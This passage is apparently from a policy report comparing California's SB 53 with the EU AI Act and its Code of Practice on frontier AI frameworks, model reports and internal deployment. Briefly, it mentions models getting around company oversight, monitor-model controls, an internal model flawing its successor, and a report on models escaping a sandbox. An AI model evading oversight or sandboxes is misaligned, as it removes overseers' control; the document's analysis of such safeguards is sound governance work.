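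For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For example, if T-4 has reached Tamarack's second biology tier, the framework needs a third, with an outline of the safeguards that a model in that tier would require. Tamarack must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

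The framework must then set acceptance criteria, the rules the company uses to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The company must explain why these rules keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests understated the model's abilities or users get around the safeguards. If a model fails the criteria, the company must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using it until the company has reduced the risk and reassessed the model.

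The Code is also more specific than SB 53 about responsibility within the company. It separates four jobs:

- overseeing risk management
- managing the risks
- supporting and monitoring the people who manage them
- giving the board, or another independent body, assurance that the system works

A signatory can satisfy this part by following a sample arrangement. In a large company, a board committee oversees risk, and executives such as the head of research manage the risks that their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or product development. This separates the person checking T-4 from the person whose bonus depends on releasing it. An internal audit function or its equivalent supports the person who gives the board assurance.

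A company notifying the Commission about a model for the first time must give its framework final internal approval within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. If Tamarack notifies on 1 March and plans a European release on 1 June, it has until 29 March to approve the framework. It must give the AI Office the full, unredacted text within five business days of approval, and do the same with every update.

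The company must reassess its framework every 12 months after placing the model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to doubt the framework or whether it has followed it, for example after a serious incident. In each reassessment, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it, and record any breaches with reasons. Each updated version needs a changelog of what changed and why.

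The public sees less of the framework than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. This makes little difference for a company like Tamarack, because California requires it to publish a framework anyway. But the summary may be all that outsiders see from a European provider below California's compute threshold.

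Companies can start from an example framework written by METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The framework marks which passages come from the Code's requirements.

### Article 55 without the Code

Article 55 sets out its duties on evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity only in general terms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

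| | SB 53 | Code of Practice | Article 55 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it | Four fixed risks, plus any others the company identifies | Systemic risks in general |
| Thresholds | The company chooses them, in any form | The company chooses them, but they must be measurable and include a tier not yet reached | None |
| Holding a model back | If the company's framework says so | If the risks fail the company's acceptance criteria | No explicit rule, only the duty to mitigate |
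| Responsibility | The company describes its own arrangements | Four separate jobs | None specified |
| Review | Yearly | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt | No schedule |
| Readers | The public, with redactions | The AI Office in full, and the public in summary where necessary | No framework to read |

The duty to mitigate still gives Article 55 one advantage over SB 53. A provider that finds a serious systemic risk and does nothing about it violates Article 55. Under SB 53, whether the same inaction is a violation depends on what the company promised in its framework.

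### Who has signed the Code

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, Euronews reported in early August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). The list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

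Many of the signatories are small firms that have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign the EU code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025) reported its decision in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* and added that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories either.

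A company that has not signed the Code has to argue to the European Commission that its own measures are adequate to meet Article 55, and the Commission assesses the argument. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code, so it may still end up explaining each departure from the Code. Meta, which has not signed, also has a safety framework, so it differs from the signatories mainly in what it has promised the AI Office about the framework's contents.

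In the first year, before the Commission's power to fine providers began in August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

### A threshold in practice

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a threshold works and how a company can change the consequences of reaching it. Version 2.2, from May 2025, set one threshold at the point where a model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. The policy gave an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background.

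A model that crossed this line needed protections that Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3. Its deployment safeguards had to make misusing the model for this purpose persistently difficult, and Anthropic had to test them by trying to get around them. Its security measures had to protect the model's weights against most non-state attackers. Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put these protections in place in time.

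Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with these protections that same month because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not confirmed this.

The current version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The main change came in February with version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research organisation, explains that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment but did not lower any mitigations already in place. A new model with the same ability to help with weapons should therefore still get those protections. But some of the protections Anthropic had planned for more dangerous models became recommendations for the whole industry. One is RAND Security Level 4, a standard intended to withstand most operations by the best-resourced state hackers.

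In exchange, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess its overall risk more broadly than the documents it releases with each model. Its policy provides for outside reviewers to examine these reports. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "subject to change", though it promises to try not to lower goals merely because it has missed them.

### No minimum standard

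SB 53's central weakness is that it sets no minimum level of safety. A company can legally raise a threshold, drop a safeguard or abandon a promise to pause, as long as its framework still covers the ten subjects and it publishes the change with a justification. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance.

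Companies had begun to loosen their frameworks before the law took effect. In April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It also removed persuasion from the risks tracked under the framework. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders.

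OpenAI's clause about rivals suggests another gap in SB 53. A company that uses an exception already in its framework has arguably not modified the framework, so the 30-day rule would not apply. A company that wants flexibility can write exceptions in from the start.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment is the clearest case since SB 53 took effect of a company openly dropping a commitment. Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly". Publicity did not preserve the pause commitment, which Anthropic dropped in a new policy published with a post saying that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic 2026).

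SB 53 may not even have required that explanation. Anthropic's compliance document under the law is the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and the company describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is probably outside both the duty to comply and the 30-day rule. Any large developer can likewise put its modest promises in the legally binding document and its ambitious ones elsewhere. The ban on materially false statements still offers some protection, because it covers what a company says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

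The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approach certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits these four companies and xAI with publishing fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. But it says the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. The legal deadlines seem to have led the companies to write longer documents without making firmer promises.

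### The case for flexible rules

Supporters of SB 53's approach reply that nobody yet knows enough to set good standards. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to address this by having companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government can then check the companies' claims and write better rules later.

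The history of Anthropic's policy gives this argument some support. The company published its first version in September 2023 and replaced it in October 2024. A statute that copied the first version would have fixed in law rules that Anthropic itself soon wanted to rewrite. Companies' frameworks still differ widely in scope and detail, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* attributes to the early stage of the field. With so little agreement, California might have chosen badly if it had picked one company's thresholds in 2025.

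This is a good argument against writing technical thresholds and test methods into a statute, but a weaker one against governance requirements. Banks have long had risk committees and auditors, so lawmakers do not need new research to require that somebody outside the product team can stop a release, or that an independent reviewer checks whether the company followed its own rules.

The argument also depends on companies changing their frameworks because they have learned something. Sometimes they do, but they also change them because of competition. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". From a published justification like this, the public learns about the market but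 very little about whether the abandoned safeguard was needed.

Anthropic's reasoning supports a legal minimum. If competition keeps a company from adopting a safeguard that its rivals do without, a rule that binds all of them removes the problem, at least among companies the law covers. California's state report of November 2026 recommends baseline standards that would be such a minimum.

### How much more the European rules constrain a company

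The Code would restrict several of the changes described above. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework, but as a signatory it has to assess harmful manipulation and define measurable tiers for it. Anthropic left sophisticated insiders out of one security standard, but the Code requires a signatory's security goal to cover insider threats, which it defines to include senior researchers and industrial spies on the staff.

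The rule on acceptance criteria also partly replaces the pause commitment that Anthropic abandoned. By signing the Code, Anthropic committed to stop developing, releasing or using a model whose systemic risks it cannot judge acceptable. The Code does not list a rival's behaviour among the reasons for accepting more risk. Rivals can still affect the security requirements, because a signatory no longer has to meet the security commitment for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

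The Code still leaves the hardest judgment to the company, which defines its own tiers and decides what counts as acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, but a company could set one so high that no model would reach it for years. The Code adds review by the AI Office, which can challenge that choice. A signatory must justify its criteria to the Office, keep the framework at the state of the art when updating it, and explain each change in the changelog.

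Suppose Tamarack wants to raise its biology threshold so that T-5 falls just below it. In California, it can publish the new threshold and justify the change by saying that its competitors already sell similar models. Officials have no ground under the statute for rejecting that reason. In the EU, Tamarack has to explain to the AI Office why the risk from T-5 is still acceptable under the new threshold. If Tamarack responds by leaving the Code, it still has to mitigate the risk under Article 55, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't.

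## Notifying and reporting on each model

A framework describes how a company judges its models in general, while three other documents each cover one model. In the EU, a provider sends the Commission a notification when a model meets, or will meet, the systemic-risk threshold. A provider that follows the Code of Practice later gives the AI Office a Model Report. In California, a frontier developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a model.

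### The European notification

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the day the model meets the threshold or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". The quotation is from the European Commission's *Article 52*, which shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026.

A company normally knows that a model will pass the threshold before it does, because it has to reserve chips for a large training run well in advance and so knows roughly how much compute the run will use. Under the Commission's guidelines, the notification is due once the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to pass the threshold, so the Commission may learn of a model before it exists.

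The notification can be short. The European Commission asks the provider to state its estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate, including any approximations. A provider planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations would write "3.0 × 10^26" and explain, for example, that it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and running time.

A provider that contests the classification should also submit test results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected tools as well. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file.

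Providers file notifications through EU SEND, a platform for submitting documents confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They use it for frameworks, Model Reports and serious-incident reports too. Companies that have not signed the Code also use it to explain how they intend to comply with the Act. These companies must still file notifications, because the Act itself requires them.

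A provider can complete the notification without having assessed the model's safety, run any tests or chosen any safeguards. Article 52 does not require the provider to seek approval or wait for an answer before training or releasing the model, and it sets no deadline for the Commission to reply.

The notification mainly serves as an early warning. The Commission expects providers to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff, and a notification in March about a model due in September leaves six months for that work. The public does not see the notification. Under Article 52, the public is entitled only to the Commission's list of systemic-risk models, and the Commission may have to leave trade secrets out of that list.

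### The Model Report

In the Model Report, a provider has to argue that the systemic risks from its model are acceptable. Commitment 7 of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out the report's contents.

The provider first describes how it trained the model, how the model works, what it can do, how it tends to behave and how it differs from the provider's other models. The description also covers how people use the model, including any use by the provider to develop or test other models. The provider must list the model's versions and supply the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's first message.

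The most important part of the report is the justification for going ahead. Suppose Company A from the earlier comparison ($4 billion in revenue, models trained with 3 × 10^26 operations) has a new model that can give dangerous help with biology, but a filter blocks almost all such requests. A has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and how large a safety margin it left. It also has to name foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail, such as somebody publishing a reliable way around the filter. If that happens, A will already have acknowledged in writing that its justification fails, and it has to update the report.

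A must also describe how it made the decision, and whether governments, outside testers or anyone else influenced it.

The Code requires A to report all results that bear on the model's systemic risks. A must explain the tasks, the scoring and, where applicable, how the scores compare with people's. It must also describe its elicitation, the work testers do to draw out the model's full abilities. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Finally, A must compare the risk with safeguards in place with the risk when testers have fully elicited the model.

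For each relevant test, A must include at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples must be random, so A cannot pick the most reassuring ones.

In the report, A must also describe the access and resources that outside testers had, or have the testers give this information to the AI Office directly. It must attach or link to any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If A used no outside testers, it must show that it met the Code's conditions for not using them.

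The rest of the report covers safeguards and their limits, security, and A's plans for developing the model over the next six months. A must also tell the AI Office about anything that changes the wider risks. The Code's examples include a new method that makes training much cheaper, and a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

A provider must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. The provider can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly supplies an interim report. The interim report must contain the justification and the information on the wider risk picture, but it can leave out the detailed test results. The AI Office may therefore have to rely on the provider's justification without seeing those results for the model's first three weeks on the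 market.

After release, the provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code gives these examples:

- a condition that the provider named in its justification has come about
- the model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power while answering
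- people are using the model in materially different ways
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
- new research or better tests suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong

Under the fourth example, A may have to update its own report if a rival's comparable model nearly causes a disaster.

The provider must also send an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if the model has not changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies under the Code as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model.

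The AI Office receives the full text, with only the redactions that national security laws require, and the Act's confidentiality rules then protect it. Signatories publish a summary of the results and safeguards only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they never have to publish one for a "similarly safe or safer" model, according to the copy of the chapter on the Future of Life Institute's website. Independent researchers may therefore see none of the evidence.

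### California's transparency report

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code lists seven basic items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
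- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

None of the seven concerns danger, except perhaps the last. A competent employee could write the whole list in an hour.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow the framework for this model. It can lawfully report that no outside evaluators took part, unless it promised in the framework to involve them.

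The developer can include the information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card, instead of publishing it separately. Many AI companies already publish these reports on a model's abilities and tests at release. According to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, developers who already disclose the information this way would count as complying. A company with a thorough system card may need to do little more than check that it includes the seven basic items.

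The developer can redact the report under the same rules that apply to its framework. If A's report describes a technique that defeats its biology filter, A can remove the description to protect public safety, but it has to state, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. No official has to approve the redaction, and the section does not require A to send anyone the unredacted version.

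A company will rarely need to redact a summary, though, because it can leave out details it doesn't want to publish. It probably doesn't have to explain those omissions, because the duty to explain redactions applies to information that a company removes from a document.

California also does not require the developer to argue that the risk is acceptable. A developer could summarise an assessment that found a serious catastrophic risk and release the model the same day, unless its own framework forbade it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 does not require a company to mitigate such a risk even in a model already in use.

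### One model from March to November

Suppose A, which has signed the Code, begins a new model in 2027. On 1 March it decides on a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. Training starts on 8 March and takes 88 days. A's engineers begin using the model on 7 June, and A releases it in the United States and the EU on 15 September. On 10 November A releases a stronger version, made by training the same model further.

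| Date in 2027 | What happens | Document due | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A settles on the training run, and the two-week clock starts | None | – |
| 15 March | Training is a week old | EU notification | The Commission |
| 7 June | Internal use begins | No notification or release report | – |
| 15 September | A releases the model | California transparency report, with the four summaries | The public |
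| 15 September | A places the model on the EU market | Model Report, or an interim version | The AI Office |
| 6 October | The longest permitted delay ends | Full Model Report, if A sent an interim version | The AI Office |
| 10 November | A releases the stronger version | New transparency report, if A considers the model substantially modified | The public |
| 16 November | Five business days have passed since A approved its update on 9 November | Updated Model Report | The AI Office |

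A gains little by arguing that the notification period should start only when the model crosses the threshold. A training run this large passes 10^25 operations on about its third day, so the argument would extend the deadline by only ten days.

From 15 March to 15 September, A has no further release document to file in either place, although it must send Cal OES summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. Internal use could also make the Model Report due earlier. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company can place a model on the market by using it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others. This probably does not apply if A's engineers only run experiments with the model. If A uses it from June to run a service for European customers, the Model Report may be due then.

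The two September deadlines coincide only because A releases the model everywhere at once. If A released it in the United States on 15 September and in the EU a month later, A would have to publish the transparency report a month before the Model Report was due at the AI Office.

A does not have to send a second notification in November, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If A had built the November model from a new pretraining run, it would have had to send a new notification months earlier and a Model Report by the release date.

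The Code requires A to finish a new risk assessment and update its Model Report before it releases the stronger version. But A has five business days from internal approval to share the update with the AI Office. If A approves the update on 9 November and releases the version the next day, customers can use it for six days before the AI Office has to receive the updated report.

Suppose Company B, with $300 million in revenue, releases its model, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, on the same dates. In the EU, B has the same duties as A, except that the Code lets it put less detail in its Model Report if it qualifies as a small or small mid-cap company. In California, B publishes only the seven basic items. The California Assembly's analysis lists this "less stringent transparency report" among the late amendments to the bill.

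A Californian who reads B's report will learn which languages the model supports, but not whether B ever tested whether it could help with biological weapons. SB 53 encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum, in line with industry best practice, but does not require B to do so. If B has signed the Code, the AI Office will have a file with the results of those tests, but SB 53 gives Californian officials no right to see it.

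### Who decides what is substantial

In November, A has to decide whether its stronger version is "substantially modified". Section 22757.12 does not define the term, and A can choose almost any method, as long as its framework describes it.

A could decide when to report based on the model's abilities, for example by filing a new report whenever its score on a dangerous-capability test rises by a set amount. The November version would probably need a report under that rule. Or A could count as new only models that come from a new pretraining run, in which case the November version would need no report, no matter how much more it could do. A company could defend the second method because it is simple and predictable, but the method would miss most of the improvements developers now make after pretraining.

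B has even more freedom, because only large frontier developers have to write frameworks. B must decide whether a modification is substantial, but it doesn't have to tell anyone how it decides. An outsider who suspected that B had skipped a report would have no published test to judge B's decision against.

Suppose A leaves the model's weights unchanged but connects the model to software that designs DNA sequences. The Code lists access to additional tools as a possible reason to update the Model Report. Under SB 53, A could argue that it has modified the product but not the model, and the text of the section does not settle whether that is correct.

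A might also release ten minor updates in a year, none of them substantial, and end up with a much more capable model. The Code's six-month rule partly addresses this, because A has to compare the model with the one in its last report to the AI Office. SB 53 has no such deadline, but a simple amendment could require a new transparency report when the changes since the last one are substantial taken together.

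The European rules also leave A to judge initially whether a change is material, but the AI Office can compare the new version with the detailed account it already has of the earlier one, including random samples of its output. In California, a reader has the previous summaries and whatever A chooses to announce about the new version.

### Frequent releases

Both laws rely on separate release dates, but developers now update their models often. If A released a substantially modified version every four weeks, SB 53 would require 13 transparency reports a year. If A also delayed each complete Model Report by the full 15 business days, the AI Office would have it for about a week before the next version came out.

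The Code reduces the burden on providers by letting them reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate and refer to documents they have already sent. They can also write one report for several models if the risk work on one can't be understood without the others. As a result, a reader may have to piece together the case for one version from documents about others.

Haste can also affect the tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti note in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that testing before release sometimes happens under significant time pressure. A company that must test and report every four weeks will tend to rely on automated tests, which are quick to repeat. It could not realistically repeat a study in which volunteers spend weeks trying to complete laboratory tasks with the model's help.

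The AI Office needs enough staff to read these filings, especially since nobody outside the office can read them on its behalf. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might pass the European threshold within a few years. They supported enlarging the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. If the unit stays small, specialists might not examine even an impeccable Model Report until something goes wrong.

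### How much detail companies give

SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for the four summaries. A could write: "We assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. It did not reach our thresholds. One outside organisation took part." If that were accurate and A had taken no other steps under its framework, it would be hard to show that A had omitted anything the statute requires. A could also publish 200 pages. Companies' past reports give some idea of the range between these extremes.

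Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were detailed, so the average report at the time was probably worse. They used STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which introduced the checklist, treats a report that fails any of the 28 criteria as insufficient for independent scrutiny.

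For most tests, two analysts separately marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three authors then settled the disagreements and invited the companies to comment. The best-documented test in the Claude report at least partially satisfied 11 of the 23 applicable criteria. The figure was 5 of 19 for the best-documented test in the Gemini report, and 11 of 20 and 8 of 22 for two tests in OpenAI's report.

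All three reports failed the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete findings that would prove the company's conclusions wrong. The Code requires a Model Report to include close equivalents of these three items (random samples, a description of elicitation, and the conditions under which the justification fails), while SB 53 requires none of them.

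Such details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a version of a virology test in which each question has one correct answer to pick. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. OpenAI disclosed which version it used, and the makers published their recommendation only afterwards. But a short summary saying that o3 had performed no better than o1 would have been misleading, even though it matched the reported scores.

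A fuller report does not prove that a company is safer. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the documentation of 50 models, giving the most weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached 80 per cent, while most providers fell below 60. But in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, which grades companies' overall safety practices, Anthropic came first and xAI received a failing grade. The comparison is imperfect, because the two exercises measure different things and were done some months apart.

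Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose information about their training data but leaves the level of detail open. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted disclosures, in varying detail. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech.

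### The case for light paperwork

The case for flexible frameworks also applies to reports, because the science of testing is still changing. If a statute written in early 2025 had prescribed the virology test in its easier form, companies might still be reporting scores that hide progress. Anthropic argued for a minimum set of flexible standards and called for system cards that summarise tests, results and mitigations. Anthropic has an interest in rules that match what it already does, but the argument against setting detailed requirements too early is still sound.

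Publishing more detail can also do harm. Example questions about biological weapons might help an attacker, and developers may accidentally train on published test questions, which makes later scores unreliable. The Code avoids most of this problem by having developers send the details to the AI Office in confidence. California could do the same with Cal OES.

Heavy paperwork can delay improvements too. If every substantial change needed a long report, a company might hold back an update that made its model harder to misuse. This would affect smaller companies most, since they have fewer people to write the reports.

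These are good reasons to avoid a long compulsory template, but they don't justify having no minimum. Stating how many questions a test had, which version of the model was tested and how human experts scored would reveal no dangerous information and take little time. Reed and colleagues found that companies could make many such improvements by copying one another's best practice or summarising details from a test's original paper. Even B could write a page of this, particularly if it had already written a Model Report for the AI Office.

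## Assessing models used inside the company before release

California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report are normally not due until a model is released, even if the company is already using it internally. In the earlier example, Company A's engineers start using its new model on 7 June 2027, and A releases it on 15 September. During the 100 days in between, A normally owes neither report, although the model may be writing A's software, processing its private data and helping to build the next model.

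Release also exposes a model to people the company does not control. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that regulators can learn about a released model from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. Regulators learn about an internal model only from the company, unless something goes wrong or an employee speaks up.

### Stronger models with fewer safeguards

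Companies often use their best models for some time before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and Anthropic made substantial internal use of Claude Opus 4.7 before releasing it in 2026. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, takes both examples from the companies' system cards. The commentary also cites a METR report covering February and March 2026, which found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

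More recent evidence comes from the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, in which one of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes OpenAI's systems as more capable and less restricted than anything the public could use. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The case therefore proves little about the safeguards on everyday internal use, but it shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders.

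Everyday internal use often has weaker safeguards too. Kwon and Casper report that companies frequently give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Internal models may also have permissions that no customer gets, such as reading the company's private code or starting training runs. A company has some reason to accept weaker safeguards and broader permissions, since it knows who its employees are and can watch what they do. But a disgruntled employee could use such a model to cause harm, and a careless one could cause harm with a badly written prompt.

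The permissions matter most when a company uses one model to build the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code and that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". If an internal model introduced a flaw into its successor's training, a report on the successor might come too late for anyone to find the cause.

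### What California requires

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company deploys a frontier model, which means letting a third party use, copy or modify the model, or combine it with other software. A's own engineers are not third parties, so A can give the model to all of them without publishing a report. A could also lend it to an outside laboratory for testing, because the definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The statute does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether a developer deploys a model by letting its parent company use it.

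SB 53 treats internal use as a possible source of catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). Large frontier developers also have company-level duties that partly make up for the missing report.

A's framework must describe how A reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". For example, A might begin with a trial by 40 engineers and later want to give the model to all its staff. If that wider use counts as extensive, A must first carry out the review its framework describes.

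SB 53 does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long or how much a company uses the model, how closely it connects the model to its other systems, or how much it relies on the results. A can choose a definition in its framework, which it would then have to follow. A definition based on the number of employees who use the model would work badly because 40 engineers could run thousands of copies at once. A better measure would be the share of A's computing power that the model uses, or whether the model has permission to change important systems.

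The framework must also describe how A assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. For example, A might have a second model check the model's actions and require an engineer's approval before any training run starts. This requirement isn't limited to models used "extensively", so it also covers the 40-person trial.

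Finally, A must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the confidential portal for these summaries. The phrase "any assessment" is broader than the rule for transparency reports, which covers only assessments a company makes under its framework. If A tests the model for risks from internal use to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice, its California summary should therefore cover those tests too.

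None of this applies to Company B, because its revenue is below the threshold. It could use its model internally for years without safeguards, and California would have no right to a summary. Company B would have to report a critical safety incident, but the harm might already have happened by then.

### What the quarterly summaries miss

SB 53 requires A to send summaries only of assessments it has carried out. It does not separately require A to assess each internal model. If A commits in its framework to an assessment before every internal launch, it breaks the law by skipping one. If A commits to assessments "where appropriate", it might carry out none for six months and have nothing to summarise. The statute does not require A to tell Cal OES that it has nothing to send.

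Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, companies benefit from skipping it or doing it less rigorously. Signing the Code of Practice weakens this incentive in California, because signatories have to assess their models anyway.

The company also sets the schedule, which it has to give Cal OES in writing, but the statute does not require Cal OES to agree. A could choose to report every six months and argue that this matches the Code's six-monthly updates to Model Reports. The schedule must be "reasonable", which limits A's choice somewhat, but nobody has yet established where the limit lies.

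The statute doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so A could cover five models in two paragraphs without naming them, giving the dates on which employees started using them or listing their permissions. Kwon and Casper add that Cal OES receives no underlying test data and has no independent way to check the company's account. A materially false or misleading summary would break the law unless A's statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but Cal OES would struggle to tell that a summary was false or misleading.

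Internal models can also change faster than companies report on them. A company that sells a model has to keep it fairly stable for customers, but engineers can retrain an internal model every day and split it into several versions. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then spends February training it on company code and connecting it to new tools. A summary sent in March could accurately describe a version the company no longer uses.

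The public cannot see the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law expressly allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it has no such provision for internal-use summaries. The yearly anonymised reports also exclude the summaries.

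Keeping the summaries from the public is sensible, because a description of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help thieves and competitors. The reason for also keeping them from the Governor and federal agencies, who may receive confidential incident reports, is less clear. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of internal models are among the most likely sources of information about national security threats, and states often lack the expertise to handle those threats.

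### Whether Article 55 applies before release

The EU AI Act has no express rule on models that a company uses internally. It is disputed whether Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, applies to a company before it places the model on the EU market.

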